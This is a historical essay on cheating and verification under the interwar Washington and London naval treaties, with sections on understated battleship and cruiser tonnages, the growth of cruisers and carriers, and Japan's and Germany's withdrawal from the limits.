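NavWeaps puts the *Bismarck* 7,600 tons over the limit. Germany laid the keel a year before it formally accepted that limit, so it is easier to show that Germany declared a false tonnage than that it broke the limit. The *Scharnhorst* was within the limit on individual ships, but by understating it and its sister *Gneisenau* by about 6,000 tons each, Germany kept 12,000 tons of its total allowance free for other ships.

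Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, says Japan understated its cruisers' weight by up to 3,000 tons each, and that this did not increase the number of ships it could have. That is true of the *Myōkō* and *Takao* classes when Japan began them, because the 1922 treaty set no total for cruisers, but not of the *Mogami* class. The 1930 treaty capped Japan's total light-cruiser tonnage, and declaring four ships at 8,500 tons each instead of their true design weight left 4,000 more tons under that cap, nearly half of another cruiser.

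Some of the excess was probably accidental. Ships tend to gain weight during construction, as equipment arrives heavier than planned and officers ask for additions. This could explain the 3 per cent excess on the *Trento* class, but not an excess of 5,700 or 7,600 tons on a battleship.

### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

The *Gorizia* was one of four Italian *Zara*-class cruisers, each with eight 8-inch guns, side armour nearly six inches thick and a speed of 32 knots. *Warship Wednesday, July 21, 2021* (Eger, 2021) contrasts their official weight of 10,000 tons with their real weight. British designers had reason to doubt the official figure, since their own 10,000-ton cruisers had almost no side armour.

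In August 1936, shortly after the Spanish Civil War began, an explosion of petrol vapour damaged the *Gorizia*'s bow near Tangier. Italy sent the ship for repairs to the nearest suitable dry dock, at the British naval base in Gibraltar. There, British constructors could see the shape of the hull below the waterline and read the draught as the ship came in, so they no longer had to guess the block coefficient or trust a declared draught. They could also allow for the fuel on board, and they concluded that the ship was well over 10,000 tons.

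This discovery depended on an accident and came late. The *Gorizia* had been in service since 1931, and the treaty it violated had four months left. Britain did not complain publicly. About a year later, the British cruiser *London* was moored near the *Gorizia* in Venice during a vice-admiral's courtesy visit.

### The hidden size of the *Yamato*

Japan went to great lengths to hide the construction of the battleship *Yamato* and its sister ship *Musashi*. Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) describes a complete ban on photography, a roof over part of the building site and a huge curtain of rope. At Nagasaki, where the *Musashi* was built, the camouflage netting weighed 400 tons. The navy also gave the ships' 18.1-inch guns an official name that described them as 40-centimetre weapons, or just under 16 inches.

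The *Yamato*'s standard displacement was about 64,000 tons. Navy General Board, a naval history website, gives more than 69,000, but that is closer to the ship's weight with much of its fuel on board. PBS gives about 70,000 fully loaded. Foreign estimates were far lower. Japanese diplomats had hinted at 40,000 tons, and the British and Americans believed the new ships would be at least 43,000. US naval intelligence later settled on 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and learned the true figures only after the war. *The truth about Japan's "mystery ships"*, an American magazine article from late in the war, included a photograph of the *Yamato* in battle but still gave its displacement as close to 45,000 tons and described its guns as "probably 16-inchers".

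Those were the tonnage and calibre of America's *Iowa* class, so analysts without measurements perhaps assumed that Japan had built what the United States would have built. Their error of about 30 per cent also shows that a gun's calibre is harder to see than the number of guns.

Despite the rope and netting, the US Navy knew by 1942 that Japan had been building at least two new battleships. The preparations were large, since Japan had to modify several yards and deepen the dry dock at Kure by several feet to hold an 863-foot hull. The *Yamato*'s size did not break a treaty, because Japan laid the keel in November 1937, after its obligations had ended. Hoffman notes that designers started work in 1934, which the treaties did not prohibit.

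### Why governments said little

Navy General Board gives a legal reason for the silence. Each government had formally declared its ships, so calling a declaration false meant accusing that government of violating international law. The consequences would have gone well beyond naval affairs, and the accuser needed solid proof that it did not have. Hughes's mistaken charge about British gun elevation in 1923 had shown the risk of accusing without proof.

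Britain had good evidence about the *Gorizia*, so lack of proof cannot be the whole explanation. The timing probably mattered more. Only a month earlier, Britain had lifted its sanctions on Italy over the invasion of Ethiopia. It was trying to repair relations in the Mediterranean and wanted Italy to join the new London treaty, and a dispute over 1,700 tons would not have helped with either.

Weapons and Warfare attributes Britain's failure to look closely at the *Bismarck*'s size to appeasement and money. The government hoped to satisfy Hitler and did not welcome suspicion of Germany, and a larger German battleship would have required larger and more expensive British ones. A close look might also have led the Admiralty to conclude that Britain should cheat too. This account is plausible about the politicians but too hard on the Admiralty, which had sought the agreement with Germany for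 the information it brought. A public accusation could have cut off that information and left Britain knowing even less.

An accuser could also achieve little. The 1922 treaty set no penalties. A power that felt its security had changed could ask for a conference, or give two years' notice and end the treaty for all five members. Either step would have been a disproportionate response to an overweight cruiser. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage decided any battle, and attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to tactics, training and weapons. If governments at the time judged the extra tonnage similarly, they had good reason to keep the treaty and tolerate the cheating.

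The Americans and the British, who accused others of breaking the limits, had questionable ships of their own. Two American carriers were overweight, and the British had not counted the water carried in the *Nelson*. Navy General Board argues that of the six countries designing battleships in the mid-1930s, only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to meet the limits. That is fair for battleships, but it does not account for the overweight American carriers.

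### Whether visibility explains the record

The three largest navies kept the building holiday for its full fifteen years. Hoffman notes that Japan completed no new battleship in that time, while understating the tonnage of one cruiser class after another. An obvious explanation is that other governments would have noticed a new battleship being built but could not weigh a finished ship. The *Yamato* fits this explanation well, since Japan made an enormous effort to conceal the ship but hid only its size.

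The two rules also differed in expense and risk, as well as visibility. A battleship cost many times as much as the extra steel in a cruiser, and for most of the period the governments were glad to avoid the expense. France and Italy put off even the battleships they were free to build. Japan also had more to fear from breaking the holiday, because an illegal battleship might have provoked the United States into building several, whereas an extra thousand tons on a cruiser carried no such risk.

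Not every navy cheated when it could. The British finished the *Nelson* under the limit, even though no foreign government could have proved a modest excess. British designers were following their own government's instructions, and the Admiralty had to answer questions in Parliament. Navies could break the tonnage limits because foreign governments had difficulty checking them, but whether a navy did so depended on its own government. Naval Gazing (2019) concedes that cheating was extensive but still considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective, and that judgement is sound for the ban on new battleships.

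For ships near 10,000 tons, the building holiday was no easier to verify than the tonnage limits, because the treaty used that tonnage as a threshold for capital ships. At 11,700 tons the *Gorizia* was legally a capital ship, and so were Japan's overweight cruisers. On a literal reading of the treaty, Japan and Italy laid down more than a dozen capital ships during the holiday. No government seems to have pursued this argument, and nobody would have mistaken a cruiser with 8-inch guns for a battleship.

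## The shift of construction to cruisers, carriers and submarines

During the holiday, the most powerful surface warship that a navy could build in any number was a cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Article XI of the 1922 treaty capped a cruiser's tonnage and Article XII capped its guns, but neither limited how many a navy could build (text in Harding and Hughes). By the end of 1929 the five powers had laid down 39 treaty cruisers, the usual name for ships built up to both limits. Building these ships was lawful unless they exceeded 10,000 tons. Several navies built cruisers over that limit and declared a lower figure.

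### Why cruisers had no total

At Washington, Hughes had proposed limiting the two largest navies to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, blames the proposal's failure on a dispute about submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against them. The United States could have eased French fears by guaranteeing France's security, but would not. In December 1921 Hughes settled for a limit on each ship rather than on total tonnage.

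Naval Gazing (2018) gives more weight to Britain's belief that it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire. Britain asked for 70 again in 1927, at a conference that France did not attend, which supports this explanation.

The limits roughly matched Britain's *Hawkins* class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Britain had designed these ships to make long searches for German raiders. Most cruisers of the time were smaller, displacing between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. American officers who saw the *Hawkins* design in wartime London liked it, and in 1920 an American admiral proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons, the size that became the treaty limit.

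### How the ceiling became the standard

Britain and Australia together laid down thirteen treaty cruisers in the 1920s, the United States and Japan eight each, France six and Italy four. Japan also built four smaller cruisers with guns of about 8 inches, and Britain built two. The United States started late, and in November 1928 it had eight 10,000-ton cruisers under construction and none complete, while the British Empire had seven in service and six under construction, according to Hansard (1928).

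The American navy wanted the largest ship allowed for practical reasons. It had few bases in the Pacific, so the General Board asked for a range of 10,000 miles. The board also wanted a speed of 35 knots, and the fuel and engines needed a large hull. Its studies found advantages in both 6-inch and 8-inch guns. A sailor could load a 100-pound 6-inch shell by hand, but a 250-pound 8-inch shell needed slower machinery. The 8-inch gun would score fewer but heavier hits and was slightly more accurate beyond 8,000 yards. The board chose the 8-inch gun and accepted very little armour in return.

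British officers had doubts about the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns even while British yards were building it. In February 1926 the Controller of the Navy, who was responsible for ship design, thought the new cruisers had too little protection for their armament, especially around the magazines, and suggested 7- or 7.5-inch guns instead. The 8-inch guns had also proved hard to load quickly. But Britain had little freedom to build the ship its officers preferred, because a smaller British cruiser might have had to fight a foreign one with 8-inch guns. A 1927 New Zealand newspaper, archived in Papers Past, complained that the treaty had immediately made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and forced every navy to adopt the 10,000-ton standard.

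The 39 ships came to about 390,000 tons, as much as eleven battleships of the largest permitted size. Not all of this tonnage was diverted from battleships, because Japan and Britain would have built cruisers anyway. Japan's 1920 building plan, which predated the treaty, already included twelve cruisers, 32 destroyers, 28 submarines and two aircraft carriers. Britain's cruiser force had shrunk from 112 ships in 1914 to 51 in 1928, and many of the remaining ships were old. The treaty's clearest effect was on the size of new cruisers, because no power wanted smaller ships than the others had.

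### Why the Geneva conference failed

President Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva in 1927 to set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined, and the United States, Britain and Japan could not agree on cruisers.

The Americans first proposed totals of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. They later said they would not discuss more than 400,000 tons for the two larger navies. They wanted about 25 of their own cruisers to be the largest type. Britain asked for 70 cruisers, 15 with 8-inch guns and 55 smaller ones, and proposed limiting future small cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns.

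These positions were too far apart for a compromise on tonnage alone. Fifteen ships of 10,000 tons and 55 of 7,500 come to 562,500 tons. Under the American maximum of 400,000, the 55 smaller ships would have had to average about 4,500 tons.

Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained to the conference where the figure of 70 came from:

1. A fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's planned fifteen capital ships needed 25.
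2. That left 45 to protect trade, of which twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any time.
3. The remaining 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one cruiser for every 2,500 miles.

Fanning thinks this argument was self-defeating, because a single cruiser could not guard 2,500 miles of sea and Jellicoe admitted that raiders would get through. The British also called 70 cruisers an absolute need, regardless of what other navies built. But in May Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had asked in Cabinet whether Britain would agree to the Americans and Japanese having 70 as well. Admiral Beatty said no, because he had based the number on the other navies' expected strength.

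The American demand for equality with Britain also had little basis in need. Churchill complained that the Americans wanted it for prestige, and guessed that they would build slowly if Britain did. In 1927 the United States had only just begun building its first two treaty cruisers.

The dispute over guns was more substantial. Article XIV of the 1922 treaty let owners stiffen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to take guns of up to 6 inches. Britain had several dozen merchant ships that could carry such guns in war. These ships might defend themselves against a cruiser with 6-inch guns, but one with 8-inch guns could sink them from a distance. A rule that confined most new cruisers to 6-inch guns would therefore have added to Britain's strength at no cost, while the Americans would have had to give up the ship they thought best suited to the Pacific. The British replied that a 7,500-ton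 cruiser could still steam 7,000 to 8,000 miles at cruising speed, though the General Board wanted more.

In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States up to 500,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. The two larger navies could have twelve heavy cruisers each and Japan eight, and most other cruisers would carry 6-inch guns. Admiral Frank Schofield, an American adviser, rewrote his delegation's telegram to Washington and took out the arguments in favour of concessions. The Americans rejected the plan, objecting to the smaller guns, to Japan's higher share and to a clause that would let navies keep some over-age ships. Meanwhile the British Cabinet had called its delegates home and told them to insist on the 6-inch gun. Robert Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government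 in protest after the conference ended.

William Shearer, whose claims about American weakness had circulated in the gun-elevation dispute, was also in Geneva. American shipbuilders were paying him because they believed limits on cruisers could cost them up to $54 million. He posed as a journalist and issued anti-British statements every day. Fanning concludes that he annoyed the British but hardly affected the talks, which is probably right, since the admirals on both sides were already at odds.

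Fanning mainly blames Coolidge and the British Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, for leaving technical experts to decide a political question. He also notes that the United States had nothing to offer. Hughes had fifteen half-built capital ships to give up in 1921, but his successors had no comparable lead in cruisers in 1927. The next three years fit both explanations. Hall (1982) describes Anglo-American relations as reaching their lowest point after the conference. Britain held back two cruisers, which an MP called "our gesture for disarmament" (Hansard (1927)), while Congress approved fifteen more cruisers. By 1930 the United States had a programme of 23 heavy cruisers to bargain with, and both countries had new leaders, Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, who wanted an agreement.

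### How the 1930 treaty set totals

The London treaty of 1930 divided cruisers by gun size. Those with guns above 6.1 inches became known as heavy cruisers, and the rest as light cruisers. The three largest navies accepted a tonnage for each type, to be reached by the end of 1936. The table uses the text at NavWeaps, with totals and percentages added.

| Type | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
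|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 tons | 541,700 tons | 367,050 tons | 70% |

The Americans got more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. Britain's total for both types was 339,000 tons, far below what it had asked for at Geneva, because MacDonald had accepted 50 cruisers instead of 70.

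The treaty also let the United States give up the last three of its eighteen heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it had exchanged all three, its cruiser tonnage would have been 338,998, two tons short of Britain's. The negotiators evidently chose the exchange rate, about one and a half tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser, to make the two totals nearly equal. In the end, the United States built all eighteen heavy cruisers.

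Japan's position in heavy cruisers was also stronger than the 60 per cent ratio in the treaty text suggests. The United States could not complete its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938. Until 1936, therefore, it would have no more than 150,000 tons to Japan's 108,400, which put Japan at 72 per cent. Japan got slightly more than its traditional 70 per cent for most of the treaty's life.

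These limits led Britain and Japan to drop planned cruisers. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had cancelled two 10,000-ton cruisers from its 1928 programme and one from its 1929 programme (Hansard (1930)). Japan, which already had its twelve, gave up plans for more. France and Italy did not accept these totals and could go on building treaty cruisers in any number.

Several of the lesser rules agreed in London in 1930 came from the failed Geneva conference. Experts at Geneva had agreed that ordinary destroyers should not exceed 1,500 tons, and that larger ones of up to 1,850 tons could make up 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. The London negotiators adopted both rules.

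### Submarines and very small warships

The 1922 treaty did not limit submarines, and France took full advantage, building 31 boats in its *Redoutable* class alone. Japan wanted large, fast submarines because its planners hoped to weaken an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, using submarines, night torpedo attacks by destroyers, and aircraft. The decisive battle would then begin at a better ratio than the treaty's 60 per cent. Japan was lawfully making up for the treaty's restrictions with types of ship it did not limit.

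The 1930 treaty gave Japan equality in submarines, but at 52,700 tons rather than the roughly 78,000 its navy had asked for. The treaty capped most new submarines at 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, although each power could have three of up to 2,800 tons with 6.1-inch guns. France also kept the *Surcouf*, a boat of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns.

Surface warships of 600 tons or less remained exempt from every limit, and navies soon looked for ways to use the exemption. Japan designed the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats at little more than 500 tons, with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. This was almost a destroyer's armament, and the hull was too small for it. In March 1934 one of the boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm with the loss of most of its crew, and Japan had to remove weapons from the others.

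### The *Mogami* class and its new guns

Japan had used up its heavy-cruiser allowance, so it turned to light cruisers. The 1930 treaty distinguished the two types only by gun caliber, so a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons. Between 1931 and 1934 Japan laid down the four ships of the *Mogami* class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. Earlier light cruisers had usually carried six to twelve guns of about 6 inches.

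These ships were classed as light cruisers, but their firepower was comparable to that of heavy cruisers. If shell weight grows with the cube of calibre, a 6.1-inch shell weighs 44 per cent as much as an 8-inch one. Fifteen 6.1-inch guns then fire about two-thirds of the weight of ten 8-inch guns, the armament of Japan's latest heavy cruisers. The smaller guns can make up the difference by firing one and a half times as fast. They are still worse at piercing armour, but this mattered less against treaty cruisers, which were lightly armoured.

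Japanese designers also planned the turret positions so that a twin 8-inch turret could replace each triple one. The dockyards made the change in 1939 and 1940, giving each ship ten 8-inch guns. Japan used some of the old triple turrets as secondary armament on the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*.

Only part of what Japan did with the *Mogami* class, usually remembered as an example of cheating, broke the treaties. Japan violated the rules by declaring 8,500 tons for ships it had designed to be heavier. Choosing fifteen 6.1-inch guns was lawful, and so was fitting 8-inch guns three years after the treaties had ended. Designing the ships to take the larger guns is harder to classify. The 1922 treaty forbade preparing merchant ships for guns above 6 inches, but no clause forbade preparing warships for them. Japan thus prepared during the treaty, without breaking it, to exceed the heavy-cruiser limit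 as soon as it expired. It later gave 8-inch guns to two more cruisers that it had begun as light ones, and entered the war with eighteen heavy cruisers, the same number as the United States.

Other navies quickly answered the *Mogami* with light cruisers near the 10,000-ton limit, which again became the standard size. The Americans laid down seven *Brooklyn*-class cruisers in 1934 and 1935, each of nearly 10,000 tons with fifteen 6-inch guns. Their ten older *Omaha*-class ships took up 70,500 tons of the light-cruiser allowance, which left room for exactly seven new ships of the largest size. Britain had been building light cruisers of 5,000 to 7,000 tons because it wanted as many as possible. It now had to use its tonnage for the *Southampton* class, which carried twelve 6-inch guns on 9,100 tons.

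### The 1936 gap between cruisers and battleships

The second London treaty tried to stop this growth with an empty space between the two types of ship. Under the text at NavWeaps, the parties could not lay down any of the following before 1943:

- a cruiser above 8,000 tons;
- a cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches;
- a capital ship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons;
- a capital ship whose main guns were smaller than 10 inches.

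The first two rules ended construction of the treaty cruiser and the large light cruiser. The other two prevented a navy from building a ship slightly larger than a treaty cruiser and calling it a capital ship. A 15,000-ton ship with 9-inch guns, for example, could have caught and destroyed any treaty cruiser, and rivals would have wanted ships like it. Germany's small armoured ships with 11-inch guns had already shown how much trouble such a design could cause.

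A gap between categories also makes the boundary easier to police. Under the earlier rules, an overweight treaty cruiser was legally a capital ship. Under the 1936 rules, an 8,000-ton cruiser could be 20 per cent overweight without being mistaken for the smallest lawful battleship, though its owner would still have broken the treaty.

The ban had a large exception. If a party thought any other country's cruiser programme affected its security, it could notify the other parties and build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The others could then do the same. Japan had not signed the treaty, so the ban depended heavily on Japanese restraint.

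None of the three signatories laid down another 8-inch cruiser before war began in Europe. Britain designed its *Fiji* class for 8,000 tons and still gave it the same twelve 6-inch guns as the *Southampton* class. The lower limit made the ships smaller, but the designers used all the weight it allowed.

### Aircraft carriers and the reuse of condemned hulls

The 1922 treaty treated aircraft carriers more like battleships than cruisers. Article VII capped each power's total carrier tonnage, and Article IX limited each new carrier to 27,000 tons. But each power could have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons within its total, and to save money it could convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap.

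| Power | Total allowed | Large hulls converted in the 1920s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 tons | *Lexington*, *Saratoga* |
| British Empire | 135,000 tons | *Furious*, *Courageous*, *Glorious* |
| Japan | 81,000 tons | *Akagi*, *Kaga* |
| France | 60,000 tons | *Béarn* |
| Italy | 60,000 tons | none |

Japan had chosen to convert the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the *Amagi* on its slipway, and Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. The three British ships were unusual wartime cruisers, with very large guns and thin armour, and had already been in service.

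Carriers could have 8-inch guns, since nobody was sure that aircraft alone could protect them. A carrier of up to 27,000 tons could have ten, and a larger one only eight. Japan declared its two ships at 26,900 tons each and gave each ten guns. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, declared at 33,000 tons each, had eight each.

The treaty classed carriers that already existed or were under construction in November 1921 as experimental. Article VIII exempted these carriers only from the age rule, so a navy could replace them without waiting twenty years if it stayed within its total tonnage limit. A history by the U.S. Navy wrongly describes them as exempt from the limits.

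The totals influenced the design of later ships. After its two conversions, the United States had 69,000 tons left, enough for five carriers of 13,800 tons each. It designed its next carrier, the *Ranger*, to that size, found the ship too small, and used most of the remainder on two larger ones, the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*. Still within the treaty, it then made room for one more small carrier by removing part of the flight deck of its first carrier, the *Langley*, and reclassifying that ship as a seaplane tender.

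The 1922 treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one did not count towards any total. In 1929 Japan laid down the *Ryūjō*, the only new ship built to exploit this gap, with a planned size of about 8,000 tons. Five months later the London treaty closed the gap, which had lasted eight years, by redefining carriers to include ships of any size. The *Ryūjō* had not yet been launched, and the reason for its small size was gone. Japan added a second hangar to get more aircraft from a ship that now counted anyway, but this made it top-heavy.

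The 1930 treaty allowed landing decks on up to a quarter of a navy's cruiser tonnage. American officers studied a cruiser with half a flight deck, but none of the three navies built one.

### Whether the treaties sped up naval aviation

The naval treaties arguably sped up the development of carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's history, the powers had mostly filled their battleship tonnage in 1922 but had hardly begun to use their carrier tonnage. An American or Japanese admiral who wanted a large new ship could therefore get a carrier but not a battleship. The treaty also made partly built hulls available for conversion, with engines that could drive them at more than 30 knots. Without the conversions, the United States would probably have waited much longer for a big carrier, because Congress was reluctant to pay even for cruisers and the navy did not lay down its next carrier, the *Ranger*,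 until 1931. By then its officers had trained with the converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga* for more than three years. In a 1929 exercise, Admiral Reeves had sent the *Saratoga* ahead of the fleet to launch a mock attack on the Panama Canal.

Carriers would probably have developed even without the treaty. Britain completed the *Argus*, with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. By the time the delegates met in Washington, Britain, Japan and the United States were all building or converting carriers, and American bombers had sunk an old German battleship in tests that summer. Carriers became dangerous to battleships in the 1930s mainly because aircraft could fly farther and faster and carry heavier bombs, and the treaty did not cause those improvements. The treaty also restricted carriers, which made the *Ranger* a worse ship.

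All five navies had unused carrier tonnage, so comparing them helps to separate these explanations. Italy built no carriers and France converted only one, though the comparison is imperfect because both could also lay down battleships from 1927. Britain had the same allowance as the United States and a head start, but fell behind in aircraft, partly because the Royal Air Force controlled naval flying until the late 1930s. Unused tonnage was clearly not enough to produce a strong carrier force. The treaties made the most difference in the United States and Japan, whose navies expected to fight across the Pacific and already had fast hulls that they would otherwise have had to scrap. These two navies probably got their first large carriers several years earlier than they would have without the treaties.

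## Withdrawal, escalator clauses and the return to battleship building

The treaties of 1922 and 1930 both expired on 31 December 1936, and the next day British yards laid the keels of two battleships, the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*. Japan had ended the 1922 treaty on the earliest date its terms allowed. By the end of 1936, France, Italy and Germany had been building battleships for several years, and Britain had planned ten new ones.

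### The ways out of the 1922 and 1930 treaties

Under Article XXI of the 1922 treaty (in Harding and Hughes), a power that wanted relief could ask for a conference if it believed that a change of circumstances had affected its naval security. The conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so any of the other four powers could refuse an amendment.

Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defence and notified the others. The others would then consult, and if they could not agree on changes, each of them could suspend the treaty too. Only the bans on rearming scrapped ships and on seizing other members' unfinished warships could not be suspended.

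No government seems to have used either article. Japan occupied Manchuria from 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but neither faced an enemy fleet that could have justified suspending naval limits.

Article XXIII let any member end the treaty altogether by giving the American government two years' written notice, though the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. One member's notice would end it for all five, so the other four could not keep it in force among themselves. But they would have two years' warning, during which every limit would still apply.

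The 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, and its members were to meet in 1935 to write a new one. It also contained an escalator clause, which lets parties exceed a limit, after notice, when another power builds beyond it. Under Article 21, in the text at NavWeaps, the United States, Britain or Japan could raise its own totals if new ships built by any other country affected its security. The other two could then raise theirs in proportion. The clause covered only cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so it did not allow a party to build a battleship in response to a foreign one. Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists the messages in which the three governments arranged in 1936 to keep ships above their totals, relying partly on Article 21.

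### Germany's small battleships and the replies to them

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines or any new warship above 10,000 tons, according to RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015). In February 1929 Germany laid down the *Deutschland*, which officially met that limit but carried six 11-inch guns. Its diesel engines gave it a speed of more than 26 knots.

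The *Deutschland* was officially no heavier than a treaty cruiser, but each of its shells weighed about 2.6 times as much as an 8-inch shell, estimating from calibre alone. It could outfight any cruiser and outrun nearly every battleship, and only a few British and Japanese battlecruisers could catch and sink it. None of the five Washington powers could have built such a ship outside the capital-ship limits, because their treaty classed any new ship with guns above 8 inches as a capital ship.

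France had the most to fear, since its own battleships made only about 20 knots. A conference under Article XXI could not have bound Germany, which was not a party to the treaty. But France had not yet used its right to build. In December 1932 it laid down the *Dunkerque*, a ship of 26,500 tons with eight 13-inch guns and a speed of nearly 30 knots. It could catch and destroy the *Deutschland*.

The *Dunkerque* also outclassed every Italian battleship. Italy laid down the *Littorio* and the *Vittorio Veneto* in October 1934, officially at 35,000 tons each, with nine 15-inch guns. France began a second *Dunkerque*-type ship the next month and the *Richelieu*, a 35,000-ton ship with 15-inch guns, in October 1935. Germany replied to the *Dunkerque* with the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, both under construction by June 1935. In July 1936 it began the *Bismarck*, which had 15-inch guns.

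The declared size of a new European battleship rose from 10,000 tons to 35,000 in the less than six years between the laying down of the *Deutschland* and the *Littorio*. France and Italy would probably have replaced their old ships eventually without the *Deutschland*, but it gave France a reason to build sooner, and each ship built in response then gave a neighbour a reason to build. Britain, the United States and Japan did not join in until the holiday ended.

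### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

Britain tried to cap the German fleet through a separate agreement with Germany. The Office of the Historian's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935* dates the start of the talks to 4 June 1935, and the two governments exchanged notes two weeks later. By then Hitler was openly ignoring the Versailles limits. The British hoped to avoid another naval race like the one before 1914 while keeping their naval supremacy, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*.

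Under the terms in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Germany's total tonnage would never exceed 35 per cent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth, and in principle the same percentage applied to each type of ship. Germany could, however, have up to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, and could go up to full equality in submarines after notice and a "friendly discussion", if its total tonnage stayed within the 35 per cent limit.

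Germany's battleship allowance was 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000-ton ceiling, or 183,750 tons, slightly more than France or Italy had under the 1922 treaty. Germany had only three small armoured ships in service or nearly complete, so it had plenty of room to build. Adding the *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau*, *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* brought the declared total to 152,000 tons, but at their true weights the seven ships used up roughly the whole allowance.

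Germany accepted the 35 per cent ratio "in all circumstances", whatever other countries built. If their building badly upset the balance, Germany could only invite Britain to examine the situation. This was stricter than any escalator clause, but Germany's permitted tonnage could still grow. Once no treaty limited the British fleet, Germany was to be allowed 35 per cent of Britain's actual tonnage, so every 100 tons Britain added would entitle Germany to another 35.

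The notes called the agreement permanent and contained no procedure for leaving. German History in Documents and Images reports that before the end of that same June, Hitler told his naval commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, that Germany would eventually build its navy to full strength and use it against Britain. He left the agreement in April 1939. WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* argued that Britain had destroyed the agreement's basis through a policy of encirclement. The German government also ended the exchange of shipbuilding information agreed with Britain in 1937. WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* pointed to the word "permanent", but by then this made no difference. Japan's use of Article XXIII had given the other naval powers two years in which the limits still held. Germany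 gave Britain no notice when it left, four months before the war.

### How the Japanese navy turned against the treaties

Japanese naval officers had been divided since the Washington conference. Historians call the two sides the Treaty Faction, which held that Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States and Britain, and the Fleet Faction, which gathered around Katō Kanji. Katō, who was chief of the Naval General Staff by 1930, insisted that the new London treaty give Japan a full 70 per cent ratio in cruisers, for the sake of national honour as well as safety.

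The treaty gave Japan 69.75 per cent of the American total for smaller warships. This fell short of 70 per cent by 1,290 tons, less than the weight of one destroyer, so the quarrel was about heavy cruisers, where the text allowed Japan only 60 per cent. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, argued that a refusal would start a race Japan could not win. The American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, hinted that he and the British might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi went to the Emperor, who told him to make every effort to reach agreement. Katō gave way, and members of the Japanese delegation in London came to blows.

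Hamaguchi then won the necessary approval of the Privy Council, which advised the Emperor on treaties. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Katō and his allies spent the next few years pushing supporters of the treaties out of influential posts, and many of those supporters retired in 1933 and 1934. Meanwhile, Japan seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations.

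In September 1934 the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Fred Rogers, warned that Japan would demand equality and give notice before the end of the year. The World War II Multimedia Database records that Japan made this demand at preliminary talks on 24 October. It wanted a "common upper limit", a single total for each of the largest navies in place of the ratios.

Japan's Privy Council considered the notice on 19 December, the date on its resolution (JACAR, *Resolution of Privy Council*, 1934). *Washington Treaty* (Waikato Times, 1934) reported great rejoicing in the navy, whose leaders radioed the news to squadron commanders and bases. In the note he delivered with the formal notice, the Japanese ambassador explained that his government had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had accepted (Saito, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Although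 Japanese designers had already started work on the *Yamato*, he added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy.

Japan's notice reached Washington on 29 December 1934, and the American reaction was mild. Cordell Hull, now Secretary of State, sent the other members certified copies, as Article XXIII required. According to his telegram to London, he otherwise only acknowledged the notice and issued a press statement. In another American telegram, published by the Office of the Historian, the sender advised against blaming Japan for doing "something she has a legal right to do". The sender thought Japan had acted illegally by breaking the 1922 treaty on China.

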